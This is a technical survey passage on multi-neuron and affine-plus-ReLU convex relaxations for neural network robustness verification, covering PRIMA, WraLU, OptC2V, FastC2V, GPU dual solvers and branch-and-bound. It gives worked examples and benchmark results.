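A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. One can describe it by listing its corners or the inequalities that define its sides, and either list may be much longer than the other. A cube in d dimensions needs only 2d inequalities but has 2ᵈ corners, while the region |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1 has only 2d corners but needs 2ᵈ inequalities.

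A verifier splits a group's input region into on/off cases by adding inequalities, because combining the inequalities of two polytopes gives their intersection. It then takes the convex hull of the cases by combining their corners, and converts the result back to inequalities for its LP. Converting between inequalities and corners takes most of the time. The best exact algorithm for converting n corners in d dimensions to inequalities takes time of order n log n + n^⌊d/2⌋ in the worst case. A group of k neurons has k inputs and k outputs, so d = 2k and the second term is nᵏ. The number of corners also grows with k.

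### Adding one output at a time

Like kPoly, PRIMA starts by bounding all sums of a group's weighted sums with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. It then builds the hull with the Split-Bound-Lift Method, which adds the outputs one at a time. The paper's two-neuron example happens to be the diamond from the example network with one corner cut off:

|a| + |b| ≤ 2,  b ≤ 1.2.

The method cuts this region along a = 0, then cuts each half along b = 0. This gives four pieces, one for each combination of on and off.

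Take the half with a ≤ 0. Its upper piece has q = b, because the second neuron is on, and its lower piece has q = 0. In the three-dimensional space of (a, b, q) these are two flat pieces, and their hull consists of the points that satisfy

a ≤ 0,  q ≥ 0,  q ≥ b,  q ≤ 0.375b + 0.75,  2q − a − b ≤ 2.

The fourth inequality is the upper line of q's triangle. The half with a ≥ 0 has the mirror image of this hull. The method then adds p, which is 0 on the first half and equal to a on the other, and takes the hull of the two halves in four dimensions:

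p ≥ 0,  p ≥ a,  q ≥ 0,  q ≥ b,  q ≤ 0.375b + 0.75,  2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2.

This is the exact hull. It has the same five inequalities as the hull over the full diamond, plus the upper line for q, which is tighter because the corner is cut off.

For two neurons, the method computes two hulls in three dimensions and one in four. For three neurons, it computes four hulls in four dimensions, two in five and one in six. Most of the hulls have fewer dimensions than the final one, which makes them faster to compute and easier to approximate well.

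### Turning hulls into intersections

PRIMA approximates each of these hulls with the Partial Double Description Method. An inequality holds on the hull of two polytopes exactly when it holds on both of them, so the task is to find the tightest inequalities that hold on both.

A point y can represent the inequality y·x ≤ 1, with its coordinates as the coefficients. If the origin lies inside a polytope, the points y whose inequalities hold everywhere on the polytope form another polytope, called its dual. PRIMA adds a coordinate to handle cases where the origin isn't inside, such as the flat pieces above. Each corner of the dual corresponds to one side of the original polytope, and the dual of the convex hull of several polytopes is the intersection of their duals.

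PRIMA therefore needs the corners of an intersection. The standard algorithm adds the inequalities of one dual to the other one at a time and updates the corners after each, and every update can square the number of corners. PRIMA adds all the inequalities in one batch:

1. It sorts the corners of the first dual into those inside the second dual, those on its boundary and those outside it.
2. It draws a ray from each inside corner to each outside corner and records the point where the ray leaves the second dual. This is called ray-shooting.
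3. It keeps the inside corners, the boundary corners and the recorded points.
4. It repeats these steps with the two duals swapped and merges the results.
5. It drops any point if another point meets all the same inequalities with equality.

In terms of the original polytopes, a ray mixes two inequalities. Take the two flat pieces with a ≤ 0 again. The inequality 1.2 − b ≥ 0 holds on both with room to spare on the lower one, while b − q ≥ 0 holds on the upper piece but fails on the lower one, where q = 0 and b is negative. The mixture

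(1.2 − b) + λ(b − q) ≥ 0

holds on the upper piece for every λ ≥ 0. On the lower piece it holds up to λ = 1.6, where it becomes an equality at b = −2. Dividing by 1.6 gives q ≤ 0.375b + 0.75, the upper line of the triangle.

The verifier remains sound even though the method may miss some corners of the intersection. Every point the method keeps lies in both duals, so every inequality it returns holds on both pieces and therefore on their hull. Missing a corner only drops or weakens an inequality, which makes the relaxed set larger.

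Müller and colleagues also give a proof that the result is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions if both lists are complete at the start, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that if an edge of one dual crosses an inequality of the other, one end of the edge lies inside the other dual, but that end may violate a different inequality. For a square with corners (±1, ±1) and a diamond with corners (±1.5, 0) and (0, ±1.5), every side of each shape cuts through the other, so no ray has a starting point and the method finds none of the hull's eight sides. The algorithm as printed would also miss 2q − a − b ≤ 2 in the example above, because the ray that leads to it starts on the boundary. The paper's worked result includes this inequality, so the software presumably does more than the printed version.

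For two polytopes with at most n_a inequalities and n_v corners each, the method takes time of order n_v·n_a⁴ + n_a² log(n_a²). The fourth power comes from the last step, which compares up to about n_a²/2 points in pairs. The time is polynomial in n_a and n_v in any dimension, but a group of k neurons has 2ᵏ pieces and up to 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities on its inputs, so the total work still grows exponentially with k.

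In practice the approximation loses little precision. Müller and colleagues measured about 360 three-neuron groups from one image of a handwritten digit. On average, PRIMA's hulls had about 5% more volume than the exact hulls, while the triangles had about four times the exact volume. PRIMA computed its hulls about 200 times faster and described them with 44 inequalities per group instead of 156, which also makes the LPs easier to solve. In a test on 100 digit images, 28 were verified with either kind of hull, but using PRIMA's reduced the time per image from 133 seconds to 15.5.

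### Many overlapping groups

kPoly divides the unstable neurons into sets of at most five and forms its groups inside them. PRIMA usually works with sets of up to 100. Within each set it chooses groups of three so that no two groups share more than one neuron, which means that each pair of neurons appears in at most one group. A set of 100 neurons then allows at most 1,650 groups, about 1% of the 161,700 possible ones, and that many groups would cover every pair.

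The paper's tests of different settings help show how much joint inequalities add once a verifier also computes its pre-activation bounds with LPs, which the kPoly experiments left unclear. The tests use the 5 × 100 network (Singh and colleagues' 6 × 100) and the first 100 digit images, of which at most 90 can be verified.

| Pre-activation bounds | Triangles only | With joint inequalities |
|---|---|---|
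| From fast bound propagation | 21 | 28 |
| Refined with LPs | 27 | 45 |
| Also refined with mixed-integer programming in the second layer | – | 54 |

The 27 images verified with triangles and LPs should be close to the limit for single-neuron relaxations, so the 45 verified with joint inequalities are good evidence that these can exceed that limit, though the test covers only one network. Using the joint inequalities only in the final LP verifies 7 more images than triangles do. Using them for the intermediate bounds as well increases the gain to 18, because narrower bounds shrink the relaxations in all later layers. Adding an exact encoding of part of the last two layers raised the total to 60.

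Larger groups did not help in these tests. Groups of four verified the same 28 images as groups of three, and so did groups that could share two neurons. The choice of groups matters less than their number. On a small CIFAR-10 network, random groups improved the bounds by about 10% less than PRIMA's groups, and doubling the number of random groups made up the difference. Using a tenth of PRIMA's groups cut the improvement to 37%.

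### Results on ReLU networks

The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 images PRIMA, kPoly and OptC2V each verified, with the average time per image in brackets. OptC2V comes from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* and relaxes each ReLU together with the layer before it.

| Network | Training | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | ordinary | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
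| Digits, 8 × 100 | ordinary | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | ordinary | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | ordinary | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| Digits, ConvSmall | ordinary | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| Digits, ConvBig | DiffAI | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | PGD | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
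| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | PGD | 459 (346 s) | – | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Wong–Kolter | 245 (91 s) | – | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

The times are only roughly comparable, since those for kPoly and OptC2V come from their own papers. On convolutional networks, PRIMA also encodes some neurons in the last one or two layers exactly, which kPoly does not do, so joint inequalities are probably not the only cause of the jump from 347 to 640 on ConvSmall.

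These results weaken the objection that joint relaxation helps little on robustly trained networks. PRIMA proved 64 of the 79 possibly provable images that DeepPoly left unproved on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig, 99 of 122 on the PGD-trained ConvSmall, and all 5 on the ResNet. An earlier draft of the paper had looser upper bounds for these networks, which made kPoly look worse on them than it was. With the published bounds, kPoly proved between 29% and 40% of the possibly provable images that DeepPoly left unproved on the four robustly trained networks, about the same as on the normally trained fully connected networks.

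Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on GPUs, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of two networks. On the smaller network, PRIMA verified 57 images in 53 seconds each, and β-CROWN verified 43 in 209 seconds each. On the larger one, β-CROWN verified 46 images to PRIMA's 43 and was slightly faster. PRIMA's LP solver, which runs on CPUs, slows it down on large networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) later combined PRIMA's inequalities with branch-and-bound.

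### Sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

The Split-Bound-Lift Method also works for activation functions other than ReLU. It only needs a set of regions that cover the function's inputs, and linear upper and lower bounds on the function in each region. For ReLU, the two bounds coincide, so they are exact.

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves, convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. PRIMA splits a neuron's input range at a point c and bounds the curve on each piece with an upper and a lower line, choosing c to minimize the area between the lines. The upper line passes through the right-hand end of the curve on that piece. If the curve is convex there, the line also passes through the left-hand end. Otherwise, its slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. The curve is at least that steep everywhere in between, so it never rises above the line. PRIMA builds the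 lower line symmetrically, starting from the left-hand end.

These pieces have some thickness, so the number of corners doubles with each output the method adds. Computing the exact hull for three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds. Even the exact hull of the pieces would be larger than the true hull of the curves, because the lines only approximate the curves.

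On eight sigmoid or tanh networks that classify digits, PRIMA verified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly did. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly verified 43 images and PRIMA verified 73. Müller and colleagues chose perturbation sizes at which DeepPoly would verify fewer than half the images, which left a lot of room for improvement. PRIMA also refined the pre-activation bounds of the fully connected networks, so we can't tell how much of the gain on those networks comes from joint relaxation alone.

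For max-pooling, each region contains the points where one particular input is the largest, and the output equals that input. Relaxing the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1] as a single operation gives

y ≥ x₁,  y ≥ x₂,  y ≤ 1,  y ≤ x₁ + x₂.

The upper bound of 1 is exact, while the triangle relaxation gives 1.5 when a ReLU computes the same maximum. But none of the networks in the paper's experiments uses max-pooling.

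The largest test was on DAVE, a steering network for self-driving cars with about 107,000 neurons and both ReLU and tanh activations. It takes a colour image of 66 × 200 pixels and predicts a steering angle. On unperturbed images its average error was 7.37°. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, PGD raised the average error to 11.46°. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, proved that the worst-case error was at most 18.35° on average, and PRIMA lowered this bound to 17.05°. PRIMA closed about a fifth of the gap between the error PGD found and GPUPoly's bound, but took 240 seconds per image, compared with 2.4 for GPUPoly. The proven range of steering angles was still 17° wide on average, so it would not be much use for showing that a car is safe, although the paper calls this precise verification.

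### Choosing groups by volume

In 2023 Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, kept PRIMA's two algorithms and changed only the choice of groups. Their verifier, FaGMR, estimates the volume of each group's hull without computing the hull, and prefers groups with small volumes. Let P be the region that contains the group's weighted sums, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the widths of the input and output ranges of neuron i. FaGMR takes the volume to lie between

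(r₁s₁ · … · r_k s_k)/(2k)!  and  vol(P) · s₁ · … · s_k.

The upper estimate is a true bound because the hull lies inside the region formed by P and the output ranges. The paper also calls the lower estimate a bound, but it can exceed the hull's volume. If two neurons' weighted sums are nearly equal, P is very thin and the hull's volume is close to 0, while the lower estimate depends only on the ranges and can be much larger. This error affects only which groups FaGMR picks, so the verifier stays sound. For each neuron, FaGMR drops any group containing it whose lower estimate is at least as large as the upper estimate of a group it has already kept. In the paper's example, FaGMR keeps six of the ten pairs formed by five neurons.

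Selecting for small volume seems odd, because a neuron that is only just unstable has a small triangle, so relaxing it jointly with others gains little. In the example, FaGMR keeps all four pairs that contain the neuron with the narrowest range. kPoly instead groups the neurons with the largest triangles first.

FaGMR nevertheless verified at least as many images as PRIMA on all the networks tested and took 11% less time on average. On a ResNet, it cut the number of groups from about 7,000 to 1,100 and halved the time. But these tests were unlikely to reveal a loss of precision, because PRIMA already verified nearly every image (970 of 979 on one network). Running PRIMA on every possible group of three did not verify more images on that network, which again suggests that many groups are redundant.

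### Wrapping the hull

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) introduces WraLU, a method that produces good inequalities without computing any hulls of outputs. WraLU takes the lower sides directly from the ReLUs. To get an upper side, it starts with an inequality on the group's weighted sums and subtracts as large a multiple of each output as the corners of the input region allow.

Ma and colleagues use the same two-neuron region as Müller and colleagues. Its corners, written as (a, b), are (2, 0), (0.8, 1.2), (−0.8, 1.2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Start with 2 + a + b ≥ 0 and add p first. The ratio (2 + a + b)/p is 2 at (2, 0) and 5 at (0.8, 1.2), and p is 0 at the other corners. The smaller ratio gives

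2 + a + b − 2p ≥ 0.

Now add q. It is positive at (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.2), and at both of them the ratio (2 + a + b − 2p)/q is 2. The result is

2 + a + b − 2p − 2q ≥ 0,

which is the joint inequality that PRIMA reaches by computing three hulls. WraLU also tries subtracting a multiple of q − b, which equals ReLU(−b). Starting from 1.2 − b ≥ 0, this gives the upper line for q. The other three inequalities of the diamond all lead to the joint inequality again, so WraLU finds the exact hull here.

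Checking the inequality only at the corners of the input region is enough for soundness. ReLU is convex, so subtracting positive multiples of ReLUs from a linear function leaves a concave function, and a concave function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner.

WraLU produces at most one upper side for each input inequality, and takes time of order d²·n_a·n_v once it has the corners of the input region. On random regions in two to four dimensions, Ma and colleagues report approximations 0.4 to 0.7 times the size of PRIMA's, in as little as a thirtieth of the time. The approximations can shrink much less on groups from real networks, judging by the 5% excess volume that Müller and colleagues measured. When Ma and colleagues put WraLU inside PRIMA, PRIMA verified about as many images as before in up to 50% less time. Much of this saving comes from giving the LP solver fewer inequalities.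 Müller and colleagues had found that computing the joint inequalities took only 7% of PRIMA's running time on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall.

WraAct extends the approach to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) first bounds the activation function by functions with two linear pieces each, then wraps those. ReLU also has two linear pieces, so the problem becomes much like the one WraLU solves. On a benchmark of 100 images, WraAct verified up to 20 more than PRIMA, and raised the count from fewer than 10 to more than 40 compared with single-neuron relaxations. WraAct handles up to eight dimensions within 10 seconds. *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) instead starts from single-neuron approximations, which are simpler to design, and lifts them into joint ones.

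PRIMA leaves stable neurons out of its groups, as k-ReLU does, so its bound on the example network is also 2.5 instead of 2.4 when x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between −0.6 and −0.4. WraLU's construction shows what including the weighted sum of the second neuron, which is always on here, would add. On this box, |a| + |b − 1| ≤ 0.2, and one of the four inequalities in this is 1.2 + a − b ≥ 0. The only corner where p is positive is (0.2, 1), where the ratio (1.2 + a − b)/p is 2, so 2p ≤ 1.2 + a − b. Since q = b,

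f = p + 2b ≤ 0.6 + a/2 + (3/2)b = 0.6 + 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.4.

The bound is now exact, although the inequality relaxes only one ReLU.

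## Tightening one ReLU by including the layer before it

The inequality 2p ≤ 1.2 + a − b, which made the example network's bound exact on the small input box, can be rewritten with only one ReLU. Since a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, it simplifies to p ≤ 0.6 + x₂, which bounds the ReLU's output p using x₂, one of the inputs to its weighted sum a. The triangle relaxation can't include this inequality because the triangle relates p only to a, not to x₁ and x₂ separately.

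The affine-plus-ReLU relaxation includes every inequality of this kind. It drops the weighted sum as a separate variable and takes the convex hull of all pairs (x, y) with

y = ReLU(w·x + v),  Lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ.

The n inputs xᵢ are pixels in the first layer and outputs of earlier neurons in later layers. The idea comes from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), in which Anderson, Huchette and colleagues described this hull using a binary variable for whether the ReLU is on or off. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* removed that variable and built two verifiers on the result.

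### The upper inequalities

The lower inequalities are the same as the triangle's, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + v. The upper ones are easier to write after rescaling the inputs. Call the end of xᵢ's range where the weighted sum is smallest its low end, and the other its high end. Let tᵢ go from 0 to 1 as xᵢ moves from its low end to its high end, which raises the sum by cᵢ = |wᵢ|(Uᵢ − Lᵢ). For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the weighted sum when the inputs in I are at their low ends and the others are at their high ends. The largest possible sum u is then ℓ(∅), and adding input i to I lowers ℓ by cᵢ.

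Theorem 1 of the paper states that for an unstable neuron, the hull consists of the points in the box that satisfy the two lower inequalities and

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} cᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)·t_h

for every set I and every input h outside it such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0. (Inputs with zero weight play no part.) With a single input, I has to be empty, and the inequality is the triangle's upper line.

Suppose we raise the inputs one at a time from their low ends to their high ends, first those outside I other than h, then h, then those in I. The two conditions keep the sum negative until we raise h, so the output stays at 0 until then. Raising h brings the output to ℓ(I), and each input in I then adds its cᵢ. These increases are the coefficients of the inequality, so its right-hand side equals the true output at all n + 1 corners of the box along this path.

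At any other corner, the right-hand side is at least the true output. If h is at its high end, the sum is at most ℓ(I) plus the cᵢ of the inputs in I that are also high, which equals the right-hand side. If h is low, the sum is at most ℓ(I ∪ {h}) plus the same cᵢ, which is less than the right-hand side. As with WraLU, checking the corners is enough because the output is a convex function of x.

No smaller convex set contains all of the neuron's true input-output pairs. For any point in the box, raising the inputs one at a time, from the largest tᵢ to the smallest, traces a path through n + 1 corners. The point is a weighted average of these corners, and the right-hand side of the matching inequality is the same weighted average of the true outputs at the corners. The convex hull must contain this average of input-output pairs.

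### Finding one inequality among 10³⁰

This argument also provides the algorithm for finding the inequality that a point (x, y) violates most:

1. Sort the inputs by tᵢ, smallest first.
2. Add them to I in this order for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
3. Take as h the first input that would make it negative.

If y satisfies the resulting inequality, it satisfies all of them. Sorting takes O(n log n) time, and a method based on weighted medians reduces this to O(n).

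A fast search is necessary because the full list of inequalities can be enormous. There are n! orders in which to raise the inputs. Many of them lead to the same inequality, but there can still be up to ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) different ones, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This maximum is 1,260 for ten inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. It occurs when the inputs have equal weights and the neuron turns on once half of them are high. If any one high input is enough, there are only n inequalities. A verifier can leave nearly all of the inequalities out and add one only when the current solution violates it. In theory, the fast search also allows the ellipsoid method to solve the LP with the complete list in polynomial time.

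Anderson and colleagues' earlier version has one inequality for every set I,

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} cᵢtᵢ + ℓ(I)·s,

where s is the neuron's on/off switch. The empty set and the set of all inputs give the two upper bounds of the ordinary mixed-integer encoding, y ≤ u·s and y ≤ z − l(1 − s). The most violated inequality is the one where I contains exactly the inputs with tᵢ < s.

Anderson and colleagues tested these inequalities in a mixed-integer solver, on 100 robustness problems for each of two small digit classifiers. For a normally trained network, the typical solving time (a shifted geometric mean) fell from 1,233 to 174 seconds. The ordinary encoding failed to solve 79 of the problems within the 30-minute limit. The second network had the same architecture, but its training penalized large weights, which left far fewer unstable neurons. For this network, the typical time fell from 435 to 9 seconds,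 and the new method was the fastest on every problem.

### Where the gain comes from

In the example network on the full input square, each input raises the first neuron's sum by 2, from −2 to 2. Both ℓ({1}) and ℓ({2}) are 0, so the theorem gives p ≤ 1 + x₁ and p ≤ 1 + x₂. For the second neuron it gives q ≤ 1 + x₁ and q ≤ 1 − x₂. The output bound becomes

f = p + 2q ≤ (1 + x₂) + 2(1 − x₂) = 3 − x₂ ≤ 4,

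which is exact, although no inequality contains both p and q.

The triangles' bound of 5 came from the corner (1, −1), where they allow p = 1 instead of 0. A corner of a box is not an average of other points in the box, so at a corner the hull contains only the true output. The triangle depends only on the sum, which is 0 both at this corner and at the centre of the square, so it allows p = 1 at both. The hull also allows p = 1 at the centre, so it is no tighter than the triangle there.

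Anderson and colleagues extended this example to a neuron that adds up any even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ. At a corner where half the inputs equal γ and half equal −γ, the sum is 0. The triangle allows an output of γn/2 there, while the hull allows only 0. The gain over the triangle can therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs (Proposition 1 of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*), although in this example it is always half of γn, the neuron's largest output.

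### The maximum of two inputs

The network f = x₂ + c with c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the larger of two numbers, and the triangle bounds it by 1.5 on the unit square. Here t₁ = x₁ and t₂ = 1 − x₂, each input raises the sum by 1, and the sum ranges from −1 to 1. The theorem gives two upper inequalities:

c ≤ x₁,  c ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding x₂ to both sides of the second gives f ≤ 1, the true maximum.

The bound is exact on every other box too, because f is a linear function of x and c, and the relaxation is the convex hull of the values x and c can take together. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box, so their theorem doesn't extend to the affine-plus-ReLU relaxation.

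The argument works only for a network with one ReLU, because the relaxation still treats each ReLU separately. If the example network's output were p + q − x₁, its true maximum on the full square would be 1, but the relaxation allows p = q = 1 at the centre and gives a bound of 2, no better than the triangle relaxation. The joint inequality 2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2 gives exactly 1. On the small box from the previous section, however, the affine-plus-ReLU relaxation is exact for the original output f, while k-ReLU is not. Neither relaxation is always tighter than the other, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* suggests combining them.

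The relaxation also assumes that a neuron's inputs fill a box. This is true of pixels in an L-infinity ball, but not usually of the outputs of an earlier layer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are such outputs, each between 0 and 1, and a verifier has found that x₁ never exceeds x₂. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is then always 0, but the hull over the unit square still allows a value of 1/2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1/2. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, warn that leaving out separately computed pre-activation bounds can make the relaxation looser than the triangle. They therefore also include the triangle's constraints.

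### OptC2V and FastC2V

OptC2V is the more thorough of the two verifiers in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. To bound a neuron, it first solves the LP over the triangles of all earlier neurons. It then adds the most violated inequality it finds for each of those neurons and solves the LP again. It does this three times for every bound it computes, including the pre-activation bounds.

FastC2V needs no LP solver. It first runs DeepPoly's backward substitution, which gives a bound and the input that attains it. A forward pass then computes each neuron's value at that input, using whichever line, upper or lower, the substitution used for that neuron. If a neuron's value violates an inequality from the theorem, FastC2V uses that inequality as the neuron's new upper line. It then repeats the substitution and keeps the better of the two bounds.

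On the example network, the first pass gives 5 at (1, −1), and the forward pass gives p = 1 and q = 2. The value of p violates p ≤ 1 + x₂, so this replaces the first neuron's upper line. The value of q is correct, so the second neuron keeps q ≤ 1 + b/2. The new bound is

f ≤ (1 + x₂) + 2 + (x₁ − x₂) = 3 + x₁ ≤ 4.

The step does not always tighten the bound this much. In the paper's worked example, which has four ReLUs and a true maximum of 3, it lowers the bound only from 4 to about 3.83.

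Bound propagation can use only one upper line per neuron, and the new line may be looser than the old one at other points. At (−1, 1), for instance, p ≤ 1 + x₂ allows p to be as high as 2, while the triangle limits it to 1. The researchers suggest this may be why further rounds of FastC2V did not help in their tests. De Palma and colleagues add that the method might give looser bounds than an LP over the full triangles.

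In practice it usually gave tighter ones. The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. All times come from the same implementation and machine. The networks and perturbation sizes are the same as in the kPoly experiments.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 429 (137 s) |
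| Digits, 9 × 100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 223 (386 s) | 269 (19 s) | 384 (759 s) |
| Digits, 6 × 200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 344 (218 s) | 477 (25 s) | 601 (403 s) |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 162 (0.9 s) | 242 (23 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 436 (55 s) |
| Digits, ConvBig | 652 (7.4 s) | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 359 (2.8 s) | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) |

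The triangle LP computes every pre-activation bound with an LP, as LP-ALL does, so its column shows the convex relaxation barrier for these networks. FastC2V was faster than the triangle LP on every network and passed the barrier on all but ConvBig. OptC2V passed the barrier on every network, but it took 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as the triangle LP on most of them and about four times as long on ConvBig.

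On the 6 × 100 network, OptC2V verified more than twice as many images as the triangle LP, though still far fewer than the upper bound of 842. kPoly verified slightly more than OptC2V on this network (441), but fewer on five of the other six networks.

The LP column also compares kPoly with the barrier. On the digit ConvSmall, where kPoly used no mixed-integer refinement, it verified 347 images and the triangle LP verified 242. But on ConvBig, the triangle LP verified 743 images and kPoly only 736, probably because kPoly takes its pre-activation bounds on convolutional networks from DeepPoly. The LP counts for the convolutional networks need some caution because the researchers set weights below 10⁻⁵ to zero to avoid numerical trouble in the solver, so they solved a slightly different problem from the stated one, as they acknowledge.

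### Replacing the LP solver

OptC2V took almost an hour per image on the 9 × 200 network, which has only about 1,600 neurons. De Palma and colleagues attributed such times to general-purpose LP solvers and wrote two specialized solvers that run on graphics processors. Both solve the Lagrangian dual, so stopping either one early still gives a valid bound. But the dual has exponentially many multipliers, one for each inequality.

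Active Set keeps most of the multipliers at zero. It starts with those for the triangle's constraints and improves them by gradient steps. Periodically, it finds the most violated inequality for each neuron and adds that inequality's multiplier to the set. In the main tests of bound quality, it added at most seven per neuron, because each addition takes more memory and slows every later step.

Saddle Point can use all of the inequalities without needing more memory. The multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums per neuron, so the solver stores only those sums. Each step again picks the most violated inequality for each neuron and updates the sums by adding weight to it. However, the solver needs a limit on the size of the multipliers. The researchers set this limit by a rule of thumb, and if it is too low, the solver cannot reach the best bound.

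On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Active Set produced better bounds on average than the commercial solver Gurobi with one added inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set also produced better bounds in less time on a CPU, so its use of a GPU doesn't explain all of the gain.

De Palma and colleagues then put the solvers inside the same branch-and-bound algorithm and ran them on 100 true robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property.

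| Network | Method for bounds | Average time | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Triangle, dual solver | 827 s | 68,582 | 19% |
| | Active Set | 422 s | 9,472 | 7% |
| | Gurobi, one added inequality | 949 s | 1,572 | 15% |
| Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | Triangle, dual solver | 534 s | 35,877 | 12% |
| | Active Set | 170 s | 1,873 | 3% |
| | Gurobi, one added inequality | 762 s | 514 | 6% |
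| Deep (6,756 ReLUs) | Triangle, dual solver | 253 s | 9,347 | 4% |
| | Active Set | 227 s | 2,302 | 2% |
| | Gurobi, one added inequality | 800 s | 392 | 2% |

With tighter bounds, settling a property takes fewer splits, but each bound takes longer to compute. On the Deep network, Active Set and Gurobi timed out equally often. Gurobi solved about a sixth as many subproblems but took 3.5 times as long. Active Set shows the same trade-off when its number of steps changes. Running it for 600 steps per bound instead of 100 cut the average time on the Base and Deep networks and slightly raised it on the Wide one. Running it for 1,650 steps was slower than 600 on all three. Saddle Point was rarely the faster choice, so its main advantage is that it uses less memory.

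### One neuron or several?

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes its method as a tightened single-neuron relaxation that passes the barrier. This sounds contradictory, since the barrier is the limit for single-neuron relaxations, but papers count different things when they apply that label. Mao and colleagues class a similar relaxation as multi-neuron.

The first counts the ReLUs that an inequality relaxes. It treats a weighted sum and its ReLU as one neuron, and each inequality in Theorem 1 relaxes only one such neuron. Mao and colleagues count every neuron whose value may appear in an inequality, whether or not that neuron needs relaxing.

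The network for the maximum shows that the same cut can involve one neuron or two. When the network is written with a single ReLU, the cut c ≤ 1 − x₂ bounds the neuron c by one of its inputs. If a second neuron d = ReLU(x₂) carries x₂ through the layer, then d = x₂ on the unit square, and the cut becomes c + d ≤ 1, which relates two neurons in the same layer, although d is always active and needs no relaxation.

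Neither usage conflicts with the barrier theorem. Salman and colleagues considered relaxations that bound each ReLU's output by a function of its own weighted sum, and p ≤ 1 + x₂ does not have that form. But the choice of usage does affect whether an impossibility result is true. For example, "No single-neuron relaxation can bound the maximum of two inputs exactly on every box" is true only if a single-neuron relaxation may use the weighted sum but not the individual inputs to it.

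## Multi-neuron relaxations inside branch-and-bound

PRIMA and OptC2V bound the whole input set at once, so they leave some true properties unproved no matter how long they run. Branch-and-bound removes this limit by splitting the problem into cases. It works with any relaxation, but the relaxation determines how many cases the verifier needs and how long each one takes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, by Ferrari, Müller, Jovanović and Vechev, presents MN-BaB, which uses PRIMA's joint inequalities in every case.

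### Why splitting leads to the exact answer

Fixing an unstable ReLU on or off makes it linear, which eliminates its relaxation error, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out. The split can also narrow the pre-activation bounds of other neurons. Some of these become stable, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that the verifier then never has to branch on them. Once every unstable neuron is fixed, no relaxation error remains, and an LP gives the exact maximum in each branch.

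Bound propagation needs one more ingredient, because it doesn't automatically use the condition that defines a case. Suppose the example network's output were −p, which has a true maximum of 0. When the first neuron is on, −p = −a. Over the whole input square a can be as low as −2, so substitution gives a bound of 2, although no relaxation error remains. The verifier has to use the fact that a ≥ 0 in this case. *Beta-CROWN* does this without an LP solver, by adding the condition to the objective with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

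−a ≤ −a + βa.

Setting β = 1 gives the exact bound of 0. With these multipliers, a verifier can also detect combinations of on and off neurons that no input can produce, because the bound for such a combination falls without limit as the multipliers grow. Without them, a verifier may be unable to rule out an impossible combination even after splitting every neuron.

### Fewer cases or faster cases

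If every split produces two cases that both need splitting again, ten levels of splits produce 1,024 cases. A bound that takes a thousand times as long to compute therefore reduces the total running time only if it eliminates about ten levels of splits.

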